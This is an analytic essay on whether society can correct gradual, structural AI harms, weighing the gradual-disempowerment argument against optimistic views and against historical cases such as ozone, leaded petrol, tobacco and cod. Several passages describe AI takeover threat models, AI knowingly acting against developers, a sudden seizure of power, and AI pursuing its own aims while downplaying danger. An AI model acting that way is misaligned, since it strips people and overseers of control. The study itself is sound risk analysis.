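# Do slow-onset structural AI harms leave society time to correct them?

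## What are slow-onset structural AI harms, and what does correcting them require?

A slow-onset structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is damage that builds up over years from many ordinary decisions, with no single culprit or malfunction. For example, a firm replaces its junior staff with software because its rivals have done so, or a ministry lets a model sort benefit claims because money is short. Each decision may be sensible on its own, and each system may do exactly what its buyer ordered, but together they can leave people with less income or less say over their governments than any of them would have chosen.

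A common reply to worries about slow-onset structural AI harms is that slow harms are visible, and that voters, courts, markets and governments correct the harms they can see. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm and how long it takes to correct.

### Harm without a culprit

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses the technology to do harm, such as faking a relative's voice in a phone scam. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. They gave the example of the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a country that mobilised its army had to do it fast and all at once.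 On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though nobody misused the trains and they worked as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

We can tell a structural harm from misuse or an accident by imagining one agent behaving differently. Stopping a swindler ends the fraud, and giving an engineer more time may prevent an accident. But a structural risk stays roughly the same, because the same incentives still act on everyone else. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

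Six years later, Dafoe co-authored *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an approach at Google DeepMind to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Shah and colleagues kept the misuse category, renamed accidents "mistakes", and added misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A deliberate takeover by AI belongs under misalignment. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Shah and colleagues left these out of their plan because dealing with them often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed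 to supply. They also warn that the categories overlap, and most real cases probably mix some bad intent, some carelessness and some bad incentives.

"Structural" describes a harm's cause and "slow-onset" describes its pace, so a structural harm can also be fast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of AI that lets one nuclear power track another's submarines and missile launchers. The second country, fearing for its ability to retaliate, would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the harm could be over within hours. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slow kind of harm called gradual loss of control, which is unintentional, non-linear, spread over many agents, and without a single defining event. Much of the remedy for it comes after AI leaves the laboratory, in how society adopts the technology and how people meet their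 needs once their jobs are gone.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The fullest account of slow structural harm from AI goes by the name of gradual disempowerment: the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, introduced it to a specialist audience. By October 2026 it had reached the general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". The argument consists of six claims:

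1. Economies, governments and cultures today broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both forms of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
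4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so drift in one aggravates drift in the rest. Economic power, for instance, buys influence over regulation, which brings more economic power.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, in the extreme case unable even to keep themselves alive.

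Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain the difference between explicit and implicit control. A customer who boycotts a café chain or votes for stricter food inspections is exercising explicit control. But hardly anybody ever voted for coffee to be sold near the office. It is sold there because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer also works for pay and can afford a cup. People have implicit control when the economy depends on them in this way, as workers and as customers, because it then mostly produces things they want. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI grows, ships and serves the coffee and also does the customer's job, money stops flowing mainly to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, sellers then have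 less reason to provide what those former workers want.

People could lose influence in this way while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Share ownership or state payments keep incomes up, but AI systems make a growing part of the decisions about what the economy produces, and people miss the change because growth figures are strong. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because machine industries outbid them for land and energy.

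Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and answer "Not necessarily." Their main reason is the fifth claim. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but firms that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, and they have more to spend as they replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing it.

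This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and it doesn't measure whether human influence is falling or how fast. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as does Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related hypothesis that smaller AI harms accumulate until some trigger brings collapse. In Jedlička's view, both accounts leave out negative feedback, a reaction that grows with a disturbance and pushes against it, as protest may grow with job losses. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and even revolution, and contend that AI would blunt each of them. The disagreement seems to be about whether resistance builds up faster than people lose their leverage, the ability to make others concede by withholding something those others need.

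### Response time and the window for correction

Correction is a change of law, practice or behaviour that stops a harm or undoes it. Somebody has to detect the harm, enough people have to agree on a remedy, and somebody has to carry it out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and describes much the same sequence as a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop can break at any point. Indicators may lag behind events, decision-makers may freeze, and an intervention may come at the wrong moment. Even when every stage works, the loop can be too slow for the changes around it.

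Together the steps make up the response time. Against it stands the window for correction, which is the time left before reversing the harm becomes impossible or too costly to attempt. Correction succeeds if

*detection time + agreement time + execution time < window for correction.*

Climate science has a published test of the same form. In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues divide the reaction time by the intervention time left, and conclude that once the ratio passes 1 "we have lost control". They estimated that reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years, while the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero. (A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change, such as the retreat of an ice sheet, continues by itself.) They still saw reason to act, because people might still control how fast the damage accumulates. Nobody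 has the equivalent of ice-sheet data for AI's effects on society, so any figure for the window is a guess. The inequality is more useful for identifying which quantity an argument depends on than for forecasting.

In a hypothetical country, regions hand disability claims over to AI one after another, each because its neighbours have cut their costs. The decisions are about as accurate as before, but caseworkers leave, and claimants with unusual conditions find that no one is able to reconsider a refusal. The window for correction is 12 years, because the remaining experienced staff could train successors until the last of them retires. Appeal statistics are late and noisy, so establishing the pattern takes 4 years. Parliament then needs 3 years for an inquiry and a law, and hiring and training take 3 more. The response time is 10 years, so the country corrects the harm 2 years before the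 window closes.

Neither side of the inequality is fixed, however. Suppose dependence on the software deepens as the regions close their training schemes and some experienced caseworkers leave early because they see no future in the job. If each year then uses up 15 months of the 12-year window, the window closes after 9.6 years (12 divided by 1.25), and the same 10-year response arrives too late.

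Agreement can also take longer. The caseworkers' union could once have forced an agreement with a strike, but the regions no longer rely much on its members' work, and the finance ministry has built the savings into its budget. If Parliament now needs 6 years instead of 3, the response takes 13 years, longer than even the original 12-year window. Publishing appeal results quarterly might cut detection from 4 years to 2. The response would then take 8 years if Parliament needs 3, which fits within the shorter 9.6-year window, but 11 years if Parliament needs 6, which does not.

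Adding up the time for each step somewhat overstates the total, because in practice the steps overlap. A region can start retraining people before the law passes, and a temporary freeze on redundancies can extend the time available for correction while politicians debate.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, simulates a process of this general kind. In the simulation, institutions in a world that already has AGI keep moving money and experts to the most visible crisis, and delegate more to AI as their own abilities decline. Without countermeasures, human capacity fell to an irreversible low in 15 to 20 years. With formal procedures for contesting decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, this took 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a model, not from observations of any government. Sahoo interprets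 them to mean that such measures delay the outcome without changing it, but an extra decade matters a great deal for whether society can correct the harm in time, and might be enough for a slow legislature to adopt better measures.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, described a race between two effects of AI. People now have a lot of influence but poor means of coordinating. As AI spreads, their influence should fall, but AI should also make coordination easier. Duvenaud considers it an open question which will happen first.

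### How slow is gradual?

"Gradual" in this literature means slow compared with a sudden takeover, but it can still mean only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues note that economies, cultures and states have changed radically in that time before. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 40% chance that humanity cedes control to AGI between 2030 and 2040, through gradual automation of industry, in a way that leads to extinction by about 2050. This is one person's judgement, but it shows how short a "gradual" scenario can be. The invented country above would have spent that whole decade on its response.

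AI progress can be smooth and still be fast. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort going into them. But they do not assume any limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time, because AI that automates research could speed up its own development and leave very little time to notice problems and react.

The last stage may be abrupt even if the earlier ones are gradual. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, followed by a coup or some other quick seizure of power. In that case, nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend when the chance to correct the harm would end.

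### Costly to reverse, or permanent

"Irreversible" covers two conditions that are easy to confuse. In year 13 the invented country has no one left who can train a caseworker. It could still bring in trainers from abroad, accept years of bad decisions while new staff learn, and pay for it all with taxes. The harm is costly to reverse, maybe so costly that no government tries. Most of what Sahoo calls irreversible is of this kind. An institution could in theory rebuild its lost expertise, but the rebuilding would compete for money with the latest crisis and with AI systems that do the work more cheaply. Costs can fall, though, and priorities can change after a scandal or an election, so a correction that was ruled out by cost may become possible again.

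Permanent loss is a stronger claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, speak of permanent human disempowerment only where people have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, though they may remain alive and prosperous. Even large-scale delegation does not amount to this by itself, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, alternatives to replace them with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Evidence that a society depends heavily on AI therefore supports the claim that reversal would be difficult. Showing that the loss is permanent would also require showing that nobody would still have the power to order a reversal.

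## Why might slow harms be easier to correct than sudden ones?

A slow harm gives a society time for several attempts at correction, and people can learn from the ones that fail, whereas a sudden catastrophe allows only one response, with whatever plans already exist. In the invented country whose regions hand disability claims over to AI, the 12-year window for correction spans three four-year parliamentary terms. If each new parliament has a 30% chance of fixing the problem, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

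The advantage shrinks if conditions worsen over time. If each parliament's chance of correcting the harm falls from 30% to 20% to 10% as experienced caseworkers leave, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. And if all three parliaments would fail for the same reason, such as a finance ministry that always refuses the money, the second and third attempts add almost nothing.

### The four premises

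At full strength, the optimistic case has four premises:

1. **The harm is visible.** Lost jobs, wrongly refused claims and higher bills show up long before the damage is complete, and journalists, researchers and the people affected report them.
2. **People have a motive to act.** Those who suffer want the harm to stop, and they want it more as it grows.
3. **They keep the means.** They still have the votes, money, legal rights and bargaining power to make firms and governments respond.
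4. **The damage can be undone.** Skills, jobs and institutions can recover at a price that society is willing to pay.

If all four hold, nobody needs to have predicted the harm. Each further job lost or claim wrongly refused adds to the number of people pushing back, and they succeed while there is still something to save. Most objections attack one premise in particular:

| Premise | Main objections |
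|---|---|
| Visible | People judge the present against the recent past, so a long decline looks normal (a shifting baseline). Some failures among automated systems take only seconds. |
| Motive | People may stop wanting what they have lost (an adaptive preference). |
| Means | Workers lose leverage as AI replaces them. People who agree on a remedy may still fail to coordinate, and institutions may act too late. |
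| Undoable | Removing the cause may not bring back the old state (hysteresis), for instance because nobody remains to teach the lost skills. |

The premises also have to hold at the same time. A harm that becomes obvious in year 10 may stay uncorrected if the people affected lost their bargaining power in year 8.

### Dealing with problems as they emerge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson sees a case for postponing work on gradual disempowerment because it would be easier to handle than an attempt by an AI system or a small group of people to seize power. He considers work on power seizures urgent because the danger might become apparent only when it was too late, and whoever was behind it would fight any attempt to stop them. If disempowerment were gradual, people could watch it happen, understand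 it far better than anyone can today, and use more capable AI to respond. Flaws in the AI systems might not last either, since developers would have years to use AI to fix them.

He also expects a strong motive to act. If everyone were losing influence, presidents and the heads of AI companies would be losing it too, and they are well placed to do something about it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which helps cooperation because anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate.

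But Davidson finds it much more plausible that a small elite keeps its influence, because it owns the capital and controls the AI systems, while most people lose theirs. The people able to order a correction would then have the least reason to want one. His argument about motive is therefore strongest if everyone loses influence, which he considers less likely.

Davidson's notes also describe a scenario in which nearly everyone loses the motive. About 20 companies develop frontier AI, hundreds more adapt it for particular markets, and several blocs of countries compete. People and firms gain an advantage by deploying AI that partly pursues its own aims, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI deserves its share of resources or that events 20 years away don't matter. Most come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. A minority still wants accurate warnings, which the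 others treat as an attack on their status. Davidson wrote the scenario to make the strongest case for the opposing view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. Anyone who looks can see the harm in this scenario, so it is the second premise that fails.

Whether to postpone work depends on the kind of work. The invented country's original schedule had two years to spare, so if its government waited three years to understand the problem better, that understanding would have to save more than a year later on. Such a saving is plausible for research into causes and remedies, which is hard to do before the problem exists. It is less plausible for statistics, because nobody can measure a decline without figures from before it began, or for a new inspectorate, which takes years to recruit and train.

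### Forecasts that leave out the response

Forecasters may also make slow harms look worse than they are. In 2016 Stefan Schubert proposed the name "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to act in time to avert a bloody revolution. Many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and programmers spent the preceding years repairing them.

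Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. "This town will run out of water by 2040" may be a prediction, or it may be a warning that the town will run out unless it builds a reservoir. Someone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will be too pessimistic, because the town may well build the reservoir.

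This is a reason to adjust gloomy forecasts, but Schubert did not claim that people always act in time. He later added that they are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they can't observe it in time or can't act once they have identified it. In those cases the first or third premise fails, so the idea offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts either one. Examples of averted disasters are also easy to cherry-pick, and overfishing and climate change are counterexamples. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes. If warnings work by alarming people, optimism can also be self-defeating, because people who are confident that somebody will act may leave it to others.

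In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička similarly argues that gradual AI scenarios leave out negative feedback and treat people as onlookers. People act on what they think is happening. For example, customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control.

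In the same critique, Jedlička describes how resistance might form. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI more often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines them opposed by "AI-loyalists", the entrepreneurs, employees and suppliers whose income depends on AI's continued expansion. Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of job protection and social security, the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly, and the United States regulates lightly. Jedlička therefore considers a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

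This is persuasive against any forecast of decline without a fight, but it is a much weaker guide to who would win. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and describes the loyalist bloc as having plenty of money and political power. The critique also faults gradual scenarios for neglecting lock-in, the process by which early choices become hard to reverse, but lock-in would make correction harder. Differences between countries could help, because a country that moved slowly might keep skills and institutions that others could later copy. They could also hurt if the slow country feared falling behind. Conflict makes the future harder to predict, but that does not show that the third premise is true.

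### Slow adoption and resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism, arguing that AI will take decades to change society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe three stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which organisations and individuals adopt those products.

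Some of the limits come from safety. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are hard to test. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

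Organisations also limit how quickly a new technology has an effect. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

If AI follows the same course, society will have a long time to correct its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI's benefits and harms occur when people deploy it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many opportunities to intervene. They expect this to remain true even if AI can improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the technology.

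However, the habits and procedures that slow adoption also slow correction. An organisation that needs 15 years to rebuild its work around AI may need as long to rebuild it around people, and legislatures also change slowly. Slow adoption therefore helps only if the institutions correcting the harm move faster than those adopting AI. The safety limits also matter least for structural harm, since firms don't need a regulator's approval to hire fewer juniors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could be too late if adoption were very rapid. In early 2025 they had seen no such case in high-stakes tasks, but we would need to measure how fast AI has spread since then.

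Their second argument concerns what governments should do with the time. They borrow a scheme with four approaches to a new technology. Governments can analyse risks in advance, take precautions by restricting the technology before anyone has shown harm, make those responsible pay afterwards, or build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before deployment. They favour resilience, which includes:

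- a free press and fair labour markets;
- technical experts in government;
- early warning systems and compulsory reporting of failures;
- legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.

The record of predictions so far supports them. Their guide notes that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by cases of "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots seem to feed delusions. Meanwhile, AI had not manipulated elections as many people had expected. A government that had prepared only for the predicted harms would have been unprepared for the ones that appeared. The guide also says the original essay should have been clearer that resilience is valuable against diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

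People have to build resilience before they need it, though, so it isn't a reason to wait. For example, a free press that has collapsed can't report the harms that a later government wants to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is in tension with Davidson's on this point.

By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had become more doubtful about the government's role. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was a normal technology. By their account, he agreed with them about slow effects on jobs but thought AI's unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. They replied, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that such restrictions burden toolmakers instead of wrongdoers and gain at most a few months before similar abilities become widely available. They conceded that slow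 adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising anything.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking". Resilience needs Congress to pass laws and find money, and it needs many agencies to work together, but procedures and opportunities to block decisions have accumulated for decades. They call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They offer this as a reason to repair policymaking, which is sensible, but it also weakens the third premise, because voting does less to correct a harm if the elected government can't carry out a remedy.

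### Elections, courts, insurers and customers

**Elections** can be a fairly quick way to respond. In Georgia, the effect of data centres on household electricity bills became a major issue in the 2025 elections for the state's utility regulator. Democrats won two of its five seats that year and a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Voters also opposed data centres directly in the 2026 elections, in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

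Money did not prevent this. Super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, put $79 million of AI-related money into 68 congressional races. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the fear that AI profits already buy political outcomes. Some of the $79 million came from a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost despite about $15 million of support from the rival network, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

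It is harder to say how many votes AI decided. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Ruddock notes that voters also cared about grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people want because they concerned a single issue. But a ballot measure needs something definite to prohibit, so it is easier to use against a data centre, which has a specific location, than against a gradual shift of decisions from officials to software.

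Courts face a similar difficulty because people who sue for damages normally have to identify a defendant and show that the defendant caused the injury. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool may be able to do this, but structural harm by definition has no single culprit. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causes among the main limits of liability, along with the risk that fear of lawsuits discourages useful products.

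The largest recent attempt to use the courts doesn't solve this problem. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies broke a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They also say that dealing with AI's harms forced them to divert resources from other work. In the complaint they warn of a permanent loss of control over AI, but they put most weight on acute dangers. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, named bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Even a victory would set a precedent for those dangers more than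 for the slow displacement of human work and judgement.

**Insurance** can change behaviour before any court rules. An insurer that sees many claims over a hospital's diagnostic software can charge the hospital more or refuse to cover it. To set the price, the insurer needs a record of similar losses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite car accidents as a good record and say that forecasts of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. Ordinary product failures will produce such a record in time. But liability insurance covers what the policyholder might have to pay others. If no court would hold a firm responsible for its small share of a structural harm, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to raise the premium.

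**Customer exit** works best when customers can tell which product hurt them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and researchers still disagree about them. Competition spread feeds driven by recommendation algorithms rather than punishing them, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to copy it. Davidson hopes for a slower correction, in which people exploited by AI visibly do badly and others copy those who are flourishing, though he doesn't consider this argument decisive. Customer exit also can't help when the buyer and the victim are different people. In the invented country, regional governments buy the claims software, so a claimant who gets a bad decision can't go to a competitor.

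### What organised opposition has changed so far

Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Since then some activists have gone on hunger strike against frontier AI development, and others have tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. Jedlička lists these as early signs of mobilisation but judges current protests too small to stop AI's spread.

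The campaign against data centres has achieved much more. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. The number of active groups more than doubled that quarter, and they now cover 49 states. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The drop might mean that opposition had peaked, or that developers had started to avoid hostile places. Both totals include delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

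State governments have also responded. Legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a pause. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that it will last up to a year. The governor suspended state environmental permits for the largest new facilities and promised to seek an end to their sales tax exemptions, according to the press release *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Texas, under a Republican governor, paused new connections to its grid and ordered an audit.

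Some local governments have paused data centre development before any developer applied to build there. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after companies approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, had received no specific proposal when it banned data centres until 2031 out of concern for its water supply. Data Center Watch reports that officials are using such pauses to write rules on land, water, noise and electricity. In these places, people noticed a problem elsewhere, agreed on a remedy and carried it out before the harm reached them.

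The campaign is good evidence for the first three premises when a harm is local and people see it on their electricity bills. It is weaker evidence about structural harm in general. Opponents mostly object to the use of power, water and land, and to tax breaks. A region that refuses a data centre can still use AI to sort benefit claims, because the computers can be anywhere. Fewer data centres might slow the growth of AI and so give society more time to correct harms, but nobody has shown how much more.

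National policy has changed less. Swenson reports that when the nonprofits sued in November, Congress had still not regulated AI development and President Trump had mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. The Democrats who won control of Congress that month say they want regulation.

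## How well have societies corrected slow harms in the past?

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, proposed a "law of slow-moving disasters": when people can see a slow disaster coming, they always find a way to avoid it. This claim is stronger than Schubert's sleepwalk bias, which concerns only overly gloomy forecasts. Adams's examples were famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and American government debt.

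Some of Adams's examples are weak. Thomas Malthus described what would happen if population grew without limit, but he did not think such growth was inevitable. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and acting to prevent it. American deficits were shrinking when Adams wrote, but the debt was still growing. The law is also vague, because "avoid" could mean preventing a harm or stopping it after it has killed millions.

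A fairer test is to take harms that drew credible warnings and ask how long effective action took and what happened in the meantime. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* and its second volume collect such cases. The table compares four well-known harms, though choosing the dates involved some judgement.

| Harm | First credible warning | Effective action | Damage meanwhile | Reversed? |
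|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1987 | A thinner ozone layer, with a yearly hole over Antarctica | Under way, until about 2066 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1970s in the US, 2021 worldwide | Generations of children with lead in their blood | Exposure yes, harm to those children no |
| Tobacco | 1950 | Gradual from 1964, global treaty in 2005 | Over 20 million early deaths in the US from 1964 to 2014 | Partly |
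| Newfoundland cod | 1986 | 1992 | Collapse of the stock and about 30,000 jobs lost | Partly, after 32 years |

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments started to act before anyone had measured a severe loss. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* reports that the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 and that the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had thinned sharply. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it has since ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

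The ozone treaty is the best case for Adams's law, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, almost 80 years after the treaty.

The world was also lucky. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later said that if manufacturers had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine, a hole could have opened over the whole planet in the 1970s, before scientists were prepared for it.

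### Leaded petrol and tobacco

People have known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee). In the 1920s oil and car companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run better. The compound poisoned over 300 workers in the factories that produced it, and several died, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where many experts warned about the danger to public health. Sales stopped, but only briefly. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976, and that the industry ignored early warnings and, as profits grew, financed scientists willing to support it.

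The American phase-out of leaded gasoline in the 1970s was partly a side effect of efforts to clean up exhaust fumes. Carmakers were introducing catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum, so it also restricted lead on health grounds. Companies challenged the health rules up to the Supreme Court and lost, as the Oxford Lead Symposium describes.

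Other countries took longer, even though the American evidence was available. Europe phased out leaded petrol between 1998 and 2005. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Energy drew up the plan for a national health study and suggested what average level of lead in people's blood would be desirable. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars. It stopped in 2021, which was 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

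The correction worked for later generations. Typical lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s. But it came too late for people who had already grown up with leaded petrol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

Tobacco followed a similar course. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Cigarette companies publicly disputed the evidence for decades. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws helped reduce the share of American adults who smoke from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. A global treaty on tobacco control took effect only in 2005, and the World Health Organization still attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco.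 Society is arguably correcting this harm in the United States, but less so in poorer countries where cigarettes became common later.

### Newfoundland cod

Fishing crews had caught cod off Newfoundland for almost 500 years before large trawlers, most of them foreign, raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977. By the mid-1980s people who fished near the shore were catching less, and in 1986 biologists working for their association concluded that the government was overestimating the stock.

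The government's estimates of the fish stock relied partly on how much the trawlers caught per hour. The catch rate stayed high while the stock shrank, because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups and crews had become better at finding them. In 1989 government scientists revised their estimates and advised a catch of about 125,000 tonnes for the main stock. Ministers feared job losses and allowed 235,000 tonnes.

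Canada closed its northern cod fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Ministers expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted until 2024. The first commercial quota after the reopening was 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch.

Canada acted six years after the 1986 warning about cod, a shorter delay than in any of the other three corrections, but still too late. The American government took about 50 years to restrict lead, yet children's exposure fell quickly once it did. The time available to reverse a harm therefore varies widely. Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from how many people it hurts during the delay, and lead and tobacco were far worse than cod in that respect.

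Adams's claim is therefore false as a universal law. The four cases better fit a weaker version, that people usually act on a visible slow harm, but often decades late and often without being able to repair the damage done in the meantime.

### When the harm weakens those who would correct it

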